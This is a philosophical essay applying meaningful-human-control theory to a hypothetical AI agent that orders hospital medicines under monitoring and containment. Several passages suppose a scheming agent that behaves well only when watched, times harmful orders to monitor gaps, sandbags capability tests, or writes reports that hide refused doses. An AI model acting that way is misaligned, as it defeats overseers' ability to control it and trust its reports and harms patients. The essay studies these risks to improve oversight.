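Veluwenkamp describes a further problem with normative reasons, which is that they may not belong to any particular person. If a woman should visit her mother because of their relationship, she has a reason that a stranger lacks. But if the visit matters only because it would produce happiness, anyone who could produce that happiness has the same reason. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral, and classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are of this kind. If they are right, a system that follows moral reasons does not follow any particular person's reasons, so the tracking condition cannot help to show who is responsible for what the system does.

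Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses to this problem. Supporters of the account could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but they would have to reject several widely held moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they would lose the support of the theories of responsibility. He prefers the third option, which is to use the tracing condition to determine who is responsible and the tracking condition only to check that the system follows the relevant reasons and facts.

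Baum and colleagues think that roles can connect reasons to people. The research-group leader has a reason to keep manuscripts confidential as a member of her institution, and a reason to make time for students as their supervisor. Even if these reasons rest on something that matters to everyone, they apply to the agent's work through her roles. In the hospital, everyone has a reason to make sure a patient gets medicine, but the chief pharmacist has a duty to keep it in stock, and the patient's doctor to report that the patient needs it.

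This answer works only where somebody has the role, a limit Baum and colleagues accept. If it is nobody's job to look after patients with rare conditions, the theory of roles will not identify an owner for their reasons. But if the hospital tried to name one and failed, it would learn something useful before running any tests.

### Running the test

The hospital can turn the theory into a four-step procedure. First, it names the people whose reasons count, who would include patients, doctors, nurses, pharmacists and managers, and perhaps whoever pays for the care. Second, it lists what each of them has reason to want from the ordering. Third, it changes each reason and each relevant fact separately. Fourth, it checks whether the ordering changes as it should.

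| What the testers change | Kind of change | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Two new patients need a rare medicine | Fact | The hospital orders more before the stock runs out |
| A nurse finds half as many doses on the shelf as the database shows | Fact | Someone corrects the record, and the next order is larger |
| Patients and doctors now prefer alertness to complete pain relief | Reason | The hospital orders a different painkiller |
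| Managers accept higher costs to avoid shortages of rare medicines | Reason | The reserve of rare medicines grows |
| A ward changes its name | Irrelevant | The orders stay the same |

Testers have to introduce the changes where they would enter the system in real life. If they type the patients' new preference into the agent's instructions, they learn only whether the agent follows instructions. They should instead have an invented patient tell a nurse, or an invented doctor write to the pharmacy, and see whether the message gets through. The right response counts even if it comes from a pharmacist or a rule rather than the agent, because the test is of the whole system. It also has to come in time, since a complaint that changes the orders after three months doesn't help a patient who needs the medicine this week.

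An agent that runs on a language model may order slightly different amounts each time, so the testers should run both versions of the month several times. Suppose the agent orders 9 to 11 packs of the rare medicine in the unchanged months. If it still orders 9 to 11 after two more patients arrive, it has not responded to the change, but if it orders 15 or 16, it probably has.

When nothing changes, the testers need to find out where the response failed. Kozlovski divides tracking into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them, and acting on the result. The doctor's message may never have reached anyone who could use it. The agent may have received the message but given it too little weight. Or the agent may have proposed the right order, and the budget software canceled it.

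Changing one thing at a time can also mislead, because reasons interact. Baum and colleagues adopt the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that a feature that counts for an action in one case can count against it in another. A discount is usually a reason to buy more of a drug, but a discount on stock that is about to expire may be a reason to buy less. Ten reasons that can each be present or absent form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations. The hospital cannot test every combination, so people who know the work should pick the reasons most likely to conflict and test those together.

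### Four properties as a checklist

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that designers can aim for so that a system meets the tracking and tracing conditions. The hospital can use them as a checklist before running the test and again when looking for the cause of a failure.

| Property | Question for the hospital |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate, and the agent stays within it | Has anyone written down which choices the agent must not make, such as who goes without when money is short? |
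| People and AI agents have appropriate and compatible representations | Do the agent and the pharmacists mean the same thing by "shortage"? |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Can the person who answers for shortages change the budget or the agent's instructions? |
| Explicit links connect what the agent does with people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Behind each kind of order, is there someone who knows that they answer for it? |

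The domain in the first row extends an idea from car engineering, where engineers specify the conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which an automated car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the question of what the system ought to do. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but it shouldn't be used as one. Similarly, the hospital's agent may be able to work out which patients would be cheapest to leave without medicine, but the hospital can forbid it to make that choice.

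A domain of this kind can also limit which reasons a system considers. Kozlovski points out that designers could forbid a car from leaving the road except in an emergency, and could also tell it not to evaluate its passenger's destination. The car would then take the gambler to his casino, and it would stay off the flower bed.

The second property is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent counts a shortage only when a shelf is empty, while the pharmacists count one whenever a patient misses a dose. If a patient can take only the liquid form of a drug and the hospital has plenty of tablets but no liquid, the pharmacists will count a shortage that the agent misses. An instruction to avoid shortages would then fail for that patient even if the agent followed it exactly.

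Specialists in engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design developed the checklist through discussion rather than experiment. They collected ideas for meeting the tracking and tracing conditions and grouped them into themes. A hospital that can answer all four questions has a better-designed system on paper, but it still has to test whether the system's behavior changes when the reasons change.

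### When the list contains only what is easy to measure

A bad system can pass this test convincingly if the testers list only reasons they already have numbers for. An example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues shows how this could happen. An employer has job applicants record video answers to set questions. Software scores the applicants by relating their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice to traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. It learned to do this from interviews with current staff and their annual appraisals. The employer wants to save money and time, and also hopes to make its workforce more diverse.

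Suppose the testers list appraisal scores, cost per applicant and hours saved as the reasons to test. They change an interview to resemble those of highly rated employees, and the score rises as it should. The cost and time figures also look good. But the list omits fairness to an applicant whose face moves differently after a stroke, as well as the employer's own hope for diversity. Software that favours people who resemble the current staff could work against diversity and still pass every one of these tests.

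The hospital records costs, delivery times and filled requests. If it supplies 396 of 400 patients on time each month, its success rate is 99% whether the delays fall on the same four patients every time or on different ones. Whether anyone is repeatedly left out is therefore a separate reason, and testers have to vary it separately by keeping the total number of delays the same and concentrating them on a few patients.

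The hospital can reduce this risk by making the list before anyone looks at what the database contains. It should ask patients and ward staff what would make the ordering wrong even if it ran smoothly, and keep their answers on the list even when there is no number for them. Baum and colleagues also want the people a deployment affects to help examine an agent's behavior over time. They do not expect anyone to list all the relevant reasons in advance, because some become apparent only when the agent gets a case wrong. A reason that has no number can still be tested with an invented case, such as a patient who can manage without a drug but would be in pain. Doctors would then judge whether the response was acceptable.

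### Whose reasons, and how much is enough

Critics can object that the tracking condition doesn't define its most important term, "reasons". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, and they accept reasons from designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers as well as users. They reply that which reasons a system should follow has to depend on the setting. A self-driving car should always obey the traffic rules, and sometimes certain unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. It can ignore the norms between a carer and a patient, which would matter a great deal for a robot in a nursing home.

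It is reasonable not to give one list for every machine, but this gives the people who run the test a lot of influence over its result. Two honest teams could examine the same hospital, list different people, and reach opposite conclusions. Baum and colleagues accept that careful people will disagree about this, and conclude that whoever specifies an agent's reasons must leave the specification open to challenge. The hospital should therefore publish its list, along with the people and reasons it considered but left out, so that anyone who thinks the test was unfair can point to the omission.

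The required level of responsiveness is just as open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a "sufficient" response and say that the level depends on the context, so a robot in healthcare should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. The hospital therefore has to choose a level for each reason, preferably before it sees any results, and run enough trials to test it. If the ordering responds correctly in all of 20 trials, the hospital can be 95% confident only that it would do so in at least 86% of similar cases. That might be enough for a preference between two painkillers, but it would be far too low for a change that could kill someone if missed.

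Kozlovski raises a deeper objection: reasons often do not settle what to do, even when everyone knows what they are. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they are hardly equal in value the way two identical coins are. Such options often have no common unit of measurement. Some comparisons are still clear. For example, an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is less just than one with fair quotas. But an officer responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages has to balance justice, deterrence and reconciliation, and may have several defensible choices. Software could give each consideration a numerical weight and calculate a winner, but the weights would be more precise than the reasons justify.

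The testers must therefore accept any reasonable answer where there are several. Suppose the hospital can afford a reserve of only one of two drugs. One prevents rare but severe attacks in three patients, and the other spares forty patients frequent nausea. If reasonable doctors could choose either, the hospital's ordering should pass with either drug, but fail if it keeps a reserve of neither or picks the drug with the larger supplier discount regardless of what the patients need. The testers can also make the case clearer by raising the number of patients at risk of severe attacks from three to thirty, then check that the hospital chooses the drug that protects them.

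Kozlovski mentions two ways to choose when the reasons don't settle which option is better. People can define their goal more precisely, or they can commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason to pursue it. He leaves open how designers could build either into an AI system. In the hospital, the doctors and patients' representatives could make the choice themselves and record it. The testers would then check that the ordering follows their decision and changes if they change it.

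## What the test shows about a contained but untrusted model

Suppose the hospital runs this test after its agent has ordered medicines for six months. The managers told the agent to keep costs down, and about once a week it has replaced a product with a cheaper version. Many of the old products released their drug slowly, so patients took them once a day. The cheaper ones contain the same drug and come from approved suppliers, but patients have to take them four times a day. Most patients hardly mind, but many patients with dementia are frightened when a nurse holds out a tablet, and they now refuse more of their doses. The agent has switched only drugs such as mild painkillers, so a missed dose causes discomfort rather than serious injury. The ward's doctors have written to the pharmacy to say they think the once-daily tablets are worth the money.

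### A drift that sets off no alarm

The containment works as its designers intended. The monitor doesn't flag the orders because their strength, quantity and supplier are normal and the model switches products slowly. Switching 25 products in one day might look suspicious, but a single switch is a small departure from past use, and a few weeks later the cheaper product is itself part of past use. No order reaches a pharmacist, and under the protocol none should, because the chance that a patient dies or suffers serious injury has not risen. For the same reason, the control claim is as sound as it was on the first day.

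The agent can drift like this without a hidden goal. Baum and colleagues describe a secretary agent whose refusals were sensible but fell mostly on students. Here too, each decision is easy to defend, and the harm to one group shows up only when the decisions are taken together. The hospital's testers find this pattern by changing reasons and facts one at a time.

| What the testers change | Where it enters the ordering | What happens |
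|---|---|---|
| The maximum safe strength of a drug falls | A rule in the monitor | Stronger orders go to a pharmacist |
| A supplier loses its licence | The approved list | The agent buys elsewhere |
| The managers cut the medicines budget | The agent's instructions | The agent buys more cheap versions |
| Ten more patients with dementia arrive | The ward's count of doses | The agent orders more of the four-a-day tablets |
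| Doctors write that these patients need once-daily tablets | A letter to the pharmacy | The orders stay the same |

The ordering responds to every reason that someone has turned into a rule, a list or a number that the software uses. Safety, the law and the budget are all real human reasons, so a contained agent can belong to a system that reliably responds to many of them. The ordering responds to the new patients only as a number of doses, so it buys enough tablets for them but the wrong kind. The doctors' letter changes nothing because no rule or alarm depends on it. Since the ordering exists to treat these patients, their doctors' view of what suits them is surely a relevant reason, so the hospital fails the tracking condition here.

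A fixed rule does not always serve the reason behind it. The managers could forbid four-times-a-day tablets on the dementia ward, but that would help only until one of the patients broke a hip and moved to the surgical ward. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a British naval defence system in the Falklands war classified an incoming missile as friendly because allies normally used that type, although Argentina had fired it. Baum and colleagues want principals to set down the considerations behind a constraint as well as the constraint itself, and would fault a closed list of rules even if it gave the right answer every time.

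### A model that behaves well because someone is watching

An agent whose orders are all good is a harder case for the tracking condition. Suppose the hospital has extended its monitor to check orders against the doctors' stated preferences. A new agent buys the once-daily tablets, but it would rather send as much business as possible to a supplier that sells only four-a-day tablets. It holds back because it expects the monitor to catch it and the hospital to have it retrained. The orders change when the testers change the doctors' preference, and change back when the testers restore it. Both of Nozick's conditionals hold as long as the monitor is running, but when it is off, the agent buys from its favourite supplier regardless of what the doctors want.

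Whether this ordering follows the doctors' reasons depends on whether the conditionals cover situations without the monitor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the right response in "a great variety of possible worlds". For the program that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow, they mention pictures with snow and pictures with green vegetation. They do not discuss an agent that responds to surveillance. But their conditionals keep the method fixed and vary the circumstances, much as Fischer and Ravizza keep to the process that actually operated. The answer therefore depends on whether the monitor is part of the process or part of the circumstances.

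If the process being tested is the agent alone, the monitor is part of the circumstances, so testers may remove it, and the agent then fails the test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view is closer to treating the hospital's whole ordering system as the process. In that case, removing the monitor creates a different process, whose behaviour is irrelevant to the test.

Without a limit, the broader reading is too generous. It would let the wolf program pass by counting photographers' habit of finding wolves in snow as part of the system, which nobody should accept because pictures of wolves on grass will turn up eventually. This suggests that the conditionals should cover every situation the deployment can produce, a rule that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not state. If the monitor is down for 0.5% of orders, the agent places about 180 of its 36,000 orders unwatched in six months,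 so the testers have to include that situation. They can leave it out if the software halts all ordering whenever the monitor is down.

Testers have to be stricter with an untrusted agent because it may choose when to act harmfully. Suppose the monitor restarts every night and detects nothing for one minute. An agent that didn't time its orders around the monitor would place almost none of them in that minute, while a scheming agent could place all its harmful orders then. The testers should therefore include any gap in monitoring that an agent with capabilities up to C could find and use.

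A contained but untrusted model is like a driver who keeps to the speed limit only for fear of cameras. If working cameras cover the whole road, traffic moves as the reasons for the limit require, whatever the drivers care about, but it doesn't if there are only two cameras in well-known places.

Even if a monitor has no gaps, a model that behaves well only because it is watched will respond only to the reasons the monitor checks for. Under the hospital's original protocol, the monitor checks for danger and ignores the doctors' letter, so such a model would have no motive to act on the letter. If it didn't know what the monitor checked, it might respect the doctors' wishes to be safe, but it could stop once it learned which orders went through.

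### The intervener who never has to act

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. He imagined an overseer who stands by and does nothing. Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, gives an updated version. Black, a loyal Democrat, has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Obama if he shows any inclination to vote for someone else. Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, so the chip does nothing. He could not have voted differently, yet he seems responsible for his vote. Frankfurt thought it "quite gratuitous" to give weight to a fact like Black's presence, because removing Black from the story would not change what Jones did or why. Cova (2017) describes a version in which a man decides to rescue a drowning child, unaware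 that a neuroscientist would otherwise have made him do it.

Philosophers use these cases to study the person with the chip, but we can also learn from them about the one who stands by. Applying them to the overseers of an AI agent extends the argument in a way that Fischer does not.

Like Black, the monitor and the pharmacists step in only when the agent is about to order badly. But Black's chip would make Jones vote the right way, while the hospital's safeguards mostly block bad orders, which doesn't get the patient treated. Jones also doesn't know about the chip, whereas an agent may well know about the monitor.

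The agent's knowledge matters because, on a principle Fischer defends, a fact affects someone's moral responsibility only if it helps explain why they acted. An agent that would order well anyway is like Jones, since it would place the same orders for the same reasons if the hospital removed the monitor. The watched agent differs because the monitor explains why its orders are good. Operators can rely on AI control without knowing which kind of agent they have, but anyone who wants to know what the agent itself responds to needs to know which kind it is.

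The same holds when the intervention depends on chance. In another of Fischer's versions, Black tosses a coin just before the vote and will make Jones vote for Romney if it comes up tails. It comes up heads, and Jones votes for Obama exactly as before. Similarly, if an order could have been spot-checked but wasn't, the possibility of a check did not change how the agent chose that order, provided the agent wasn't taking that possibility into account.

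Fischer and Ravizza's theory distinguishes guiding an action from being able to prevent it. In Philosophy Talk's *Did I Cheat?*, Fischer explains guidance control as acting freely and regulative control as the freedom to do otherwise. Jones could not have voted any other way, because Black could have prevented it, but Jones still guided his vote and Black did not.

For dangerous orders, the hospital's overseers are in Black's position. If an order for the wrong strength reaches them, they can stop it. But they did not choose the four-a-day tablets or compare them with anything else, and their reasons do not explain why the agent bought them. They also have little power to prevent orders for these tablets, because although they are entitled to refuse them, no alarm prompts them to look.

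The power to prevent something still matters, because overseers mostly let things through. Fischer describes a man who sees a child struggling in the sea and walks on because he can't be bothered to help. He seems responsible for failing to save the child. But if sharks he knew nothing about would have eaten him on the way, he seems responsible at most for not trying. A pharmacist who approves a harmful order is in a similar position if the software would have released it whatever she did, and it is misleading to say that she let it through.

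Frankfurt's later work offers a reply for the overseers. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that control is what identifies agency, and presents Frankfurt's idea of guidance as a way to understand this. Frankfurt's example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is content with its speed and direction and touches nothing, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to step in. By the same reasoning, pharmacists who let good orders pass are guiding them.

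That is convincing for dangerous orders, because the pharmacists know what a wrong strength looks like and would act on it. But Frankfurt's driver presumably also knows where he is going and would notice a wrong turning. The pharmacists are more like a driver who watches for obstacles and lets the car pick the road. Their readiness to intervene gives them some control over the safety of the journey but not over its destination.

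Treating the whole ordering system as the agent partly changes the answer. The monitor and the pharmacists are then part of the process, unlike Black, who stands outside it. Their role is like that of second thoughts in a person's decision. Someone who feels a temptation and thinks better of it has still guided her own action. On this view, the system steers its orders away from dangerous strengths, and the watched agent's preference for one supplier is like a temptation that the rest of the system overcomes. The drift is still a failure, because no part of the system responds to the doctors' letter. The comparison with a person is also limited, because a scheming agent may well study the monitor for weak moments, which a temptation doesn't do to a person's conscience.

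### Separate lanes and indifferent parts

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that designers can strengthen meaningful human control either by making a machine more responsive or by changing its environment so that it meets fewer morally difficult situations. For example, separate lanes keep an automated car away from cyclists it cannot handle. Similarly, the hospital's supplier list keeps the agent away from dealers in counterfeit drugs. Baum and colleagues also list containment alongside alignment as a way to bind an agent to its principal's reasons. Containment can therefore count towards the tracking condition.

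The argument works well for reasons to avoid something, but less well for reasons to provide something. A car that never meets a cyclist cannot hit one, and an agent that cannot order concentrated potassium cannot order too much of it. But a lane won't take the passenger to the right address, and no restriction on the agent will get the patients with dementia suitable tablets unless somebody first works out what is suitable. The hospital also can't keep these patients out of the agent's way, as the lanes do with cyclists, because the agent's job is to order their medicines.

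A bike lane also reflects the reasons that held when it was built. If cyclists switch to cargo bikes that are too wide for the lane, it no longer protects them until someone widens it. Testers can check for this problem by changing a reason and seeing whether anyone changes the limit. Suppose a drug on the hospital's permitted list turns out to harm people with kidney disease. If a pharmacist removes it within a day, the list is part of a system that responds to reasons, but if it stays there for a year, the list only reflects what was right when it was written.

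Another reply is that the tracking condition applies to the whole system, so the agent could pursue only low costs as long as a pharmacist read the doctors' letters and corrected the orders. This reply holds whenever some other part of the system responds to the relevant reason and can change the result, but nobody in the drifting hospital has that job.

It can also fail when the indifferent part controls what the others know. Suppose the agent compiles the monthly report that the pharmacists check for problems, and includes only the share of requests it has filled. The pharmacists will see a figure close to 100% and no mention of refused doses. Their ability to respond to the patients then depends on the agent, the only part of the system that nobody has reason to trust.

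### Tracking without safety

A system can also be under meaningful human control without being safe. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, a commander knowingly uses an unlawful weapon. The weapon responds to her reasons, so the tracking condition holds. They think the tracing condition holds too, because she is clearly culpable for a deliberate attack. The attack is wrong even though it meets both conditions.

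The hospital's managers could behave like the commander. They might read and understand the doctors' letter but keep the cheap tablets because patients with dementia rarely complain. The ordering would follow the managers' reasons exactly, since the agent would buy different tablets if they changed their minds. AI control would not help these patients, because it guards against the model rather than the people who run it, and the patients' discomfort is not part of H. On Veluwenkamp's view, which Baum and colleagues share, the ordering would fail the tracking condition. However, the testers cannot conclude this until someone has settled which reasons are good.

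A system can also follow human reasons in every test and still be unsafe if the tests cover only accidents. For example, a second hospital might have an agent that responds correctly to shortages, doctors' letters and patients' preferences, and managers so pleased with it that they have kept few safeguards. Their testers changed the reasons and the facts, but never considered that the agent might have a different aim. If it is scheming, it may have responded correctly in order to stay in use, and little will stop it when it decides to act. Separate lanes have the same weakness, because a painted line is enough for drivers who try to stay in their lane but won't stop one who wants to hit a cyclist.

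Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account relies at one point on people's good will. In their example, a pilot ought to check that his aircraft's systems will let him do what he should, but he cannot inspect everything himself, so he depends on the expertise and "good will" of engineers, inspectors, mechanics and others. That is reasonable in aviation, but an operator with an untrusted model cannot depend on the model's good will. The account does allow for enemies, but in its example they are outside the system. It draws on a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general must consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software.

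Baum and colleagues also consider attacks, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text an agent reads. They rely on alignment and containment together to defend against these attacks, and set no separate requirement for that defence. Their framework therefore depends on containment working, but does not establish whether it does.

A defender of the tracking condition could correctly reply that a scheming agent never met it, because the agent would stop following human reasons in some relevant situation. So the fault is in the testing, not the standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. Testers can hardly demonstrate that an untrusted model is responsive unless a red team has played the model's part and tried its hardest to cause harm.

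Neither standard implies the other, because the control claim must hold across different motivations the model might have, while the tracking condition must hold as the human reasons and the facts change, but only for the model's actual motivation.

| Case | Control claim | Tracking condition |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drifts towards cheaper tablets | Holds | Fails for the doctors' reasons |
| The agent behaves well only because of a monitor without gaps | Holds if the safeguards withstand a red team | Holds only for the reasons the monitor checks |
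| The managers knowingly neglect one group of patients | Holds | Holds for the managers' own reasons, but fails if only good reasons count |
| The agent passes every tracking test, but no red team has attacked the safeguards | Nobody has shown that it holds | Seems to hold, but nobody has demonstrated it |

One could require the agent's medicine orders to follow every relevant human reason, whatever the agent wants. A hospital can come close to this for reasons to avoid something, since a well-designed limit blocks a bad order from any agent. Reasons to provide something are harder to guarantee, because if the agent might not choose the right medicine, a person or another system has to be ready to choose it in time. To guarantee this for every order, the hospital would need enough pharmacists to redo all of the agent's work.

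## Who answers for what a contained model does

When one of the agent's orders harms a patient, the patient or her family will want someone to explain it. The tracing condition is meant to ensure that such a person exists. It requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys a system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects because of their role.

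Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think making a person responsible for a system should help prevent accidents as well as establish who is to blame for them. Someone who understands what the system can do and expects to answer for it has the knowledge and the motive to prevent harm.

### Responsibility that starts with an earlier choice

The condition grew out of the ownership half of guidance control, which requires a person to have made the process behind her actions her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine this with the idea that responsibility for an action can trace back to an earlier one. A drunk driver may be in no state to respond to anything when he hits a pedestrian, but he is responsible for the accident because he chose to drink while sober, knowing he would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

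This example involves one man at two times, while a machine usually involves many people, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add an example from aviation. Modern aircraft have systems that swerve to avoid a collision, and pilots normally leave such emergencies to them. But a pilot may override the system if, for example, the other aircraft's pilot has plainly overridden his own system. If the cockpit then prevents him from doing what he ought to do, he may still be responsible for the collision, because he should have checked beforehand that he could do it. Designers have a duty to make that check reasonably easy, much as Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to let overseers understand a system's limits.

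In the hospital, a pharmacist should find out before her first shift whether the software can release an order she has refused. If it can't according to the manual, but it does anyway, whoever wrote the manual or changed the software is responsible.

### Knowing the limits but not the motives

Nobody at the hospital knows the agent's motivations, but someone there may still understand it well enough to meet the tracing condition, which mentions capabilities and effects but not motivations.

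Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people can answer for a system whose workings they cannot explain, provided they know its limits, including its opacity, and know their duty to prevent harm. A trained commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission is culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. The same goes for a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

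The control claim gives the hospital's chief pharmacist this kind of knowledge: the limits of what the agent can do, what the safeguards stop, and how much risk of serious harm remains. She is like someone who adopts a dog with an unknown past and muzzles it before taking it to the park. The owner can answer for taking the dog there even though she doesn't know whether it would bite.

This may not be enough. The claim covers only death and serious injury, so the chief pharmacist learns little from it about the agent's other effects, such as the switch to tablets that frighten patients with dementia. Even her knowledge of the agent's capabilities depends partly on its motivations, because a model that deliberately does badly on tests will seem less capable than it is.

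Knowing the limits also doesn't enable people to explain individual decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves say that a doctor who uses AI for diagnosis must remain able to understand how it works and explain her decisions to patients. If a patient asks why the hospital changed her tablets, the chief pharmacist doesn't answer her question by saying that the agent could not have made a fatal change.

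A deeper objection concerns ownership. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want someone to endorse the system's way of deciding as well as understand it. If the agent is scheming, orders sent in the hospital's name serve aims that nobody there has endorsed, and the hospital is like a brainwashed person acting on someone else's reasons.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Knowing the limits is enough for the chief pharmacist to answer for the decision to use the agent and for the serious harms the safeguards were supposed to prevent, but not to explain why the agent placed a particular order. If she keeps the stock figures, instructions and requests the agent had at the time, she can judge whether the order was reasonable, though not what the agent was aiming at.

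She must also understand the evidence, and a signature on an approval form does not show that she does. Dan Saxon lists what a general must weigh before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with defenders of existing military procedures that a commander can be in control without being close to the attack in time or space. But they deny that a procedure requiring a commander to judge all these things is enough to make her able to do so.

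### Knowledge in one place, responsibility in another

A system can fail the tracing condition even if some people understand its limits and nobody intends to misuse it, because the same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the programmers of a weapon know what it cannot do, but they don't feel responsible for its use because they assume the commanders will decide properly. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs, but they overrate the machine because they are poorly trained or inexperienced.

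The same thing could easily happen in the hospital. Suppose the developer's engineers know that the monitor misses most orders that slowly run down the stock of an emergency drug, but the sales brochure says only that it catches 90% of harmful orders.

| Who | What they understand | What they think they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's engineers | Which harmful orders the monitor misses | Whether the software works as specified; its use is the hospital's business |
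| The hospital's managers | The 90% figure in the brochure | The safety of the ordering |
| The pharmacist on duty | The flagged orders in front of her | The orders she approves |

When an emergency drug runs out, the managers can say that they relied on the developer's figure, and the engineers can say that they never decided how anyone would use the monitor. The pharmacist never saw the orders. The hospital could repair this by making sure the chief pharmacist sees and understands the detailed results. An engineer could instead take responsibility for how the hospital uses the monitor, but he would need some say in it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider it more controversial to hold developers culpable than to hold managers culpable, because developers have less power over the decision to deploy.

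Writing the responsibility into a contract would not be enough either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who increasingly rely on computers to make decisions can feel less responsible for the consequences. They think a machine may still be outside meaningful human control if a commander has a strict legal duty but does not see the machine's actions as her own. They therefore want training to cover people's responsibilities as well as the technology.

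### Blame for the nearest person

The pharmacist in the table understands the least about the system and has the least power to change it, but she may still get the blame because her name is in the log. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite on scapegoating, Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame and largely shields the technology and the organisation behind it.

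Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a real accident of this kind. In March 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode, with an operator on board, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator on the grounds that she could have intervened and did not. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find this too simple, because Uber had chosen to test features that were not yet safe on a public road, and Arizona's authorities had allowed such tests to attract technology companies. Both seem to bear some of the moral blame, and they owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation of their choices.

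The operator may still have done something wrong. A pharmacist who approves a lethal order without reading it has done something wrong, even if her employer gave her far too many orders to read. But it would be a mistake to end the inquiry with her, because the employer would then have little reason to reduce the workload for the next pharmacist.

### Four kinds of gap

People who worry that nobody will be responsible for what AI does usually start from a dilemma that the philosopher Andreas Matthias set out in 2004. He argued that responsibility requires knowledge and control, but nobody can fully predict a machine that keeps learning, so society must give up either such machines or holding people responsible for what the machines do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the dilemma concerns only blame, and that there are at least four separate responsibility gaps.

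| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame for a wrong | Everyone involved in a harmful order has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient why her tablets have changed |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | Only a private company's engineers know why a public hospital never stocks a certain drug |
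| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | The developer's managers think only about how much time the agent saves |

These gaps have different causes, some older than AI. Large bureaucracies have long been able to do harm through many small contributions, none serious enough to blame anyone for. Software can make this worse by moving decisions from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts whom the public never sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American states that used private contractors' systems to allocate welfare benefits. When the systems made mistakes, some contractors could not or would not explain why.

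Closing one gap may leave the others open. If the hospital joined a scheme that compensated every injured patient regardless of fault, patients would get their money sooner. But nobody would have to explain anything to them, and the developer might have less reason to prevent the next injury.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. They think society can accept the same from machines if the risk is as low as is technologically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but object that people disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI. They also fear that experts would set their own standard. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on what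 other doctors consider acceptable. Similarly, if the developer alone decided that a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm was low enough, the patients would have good reason to object.

### A shortage of responsibility or of control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but there is no human anyone can blame. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone, and the definition contradicts itself.

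The argument is valid, but it depends on how one uses the word "fitting". A grieving family might sensibly say that their anger is fitting even though they have nobody to direct it at. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's explanation of why people believe in the gaps is more useful. Sometimes a terrible event is an accident, and blame was never called for. In other cases people stop looking for someone to blame too soon. Suppose a factory's safety officers and managers fail to put crucial safety measures in place, and a machine injures a worker. The machine operators have an excuse, but the safety officers and managers are indirectly to blame, as the drunk driver is for his earlier choice.

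They also warn against asking how much blame a human would deserve for doing what the machine did. A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and when a young child breaks something, nobody concludes that some blame must be left over.

In their view the real problem is a control gap, which exists when an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. An agent has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and emulates it by acting as if it could. They measure the shortfall by the risk to others. A drunk driver has a control gap as soon as he sets off, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A careful driver who is dazzled by the sun may have no control gap, even if he causes a terrible accident. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to prevent or close such gaps in machines.

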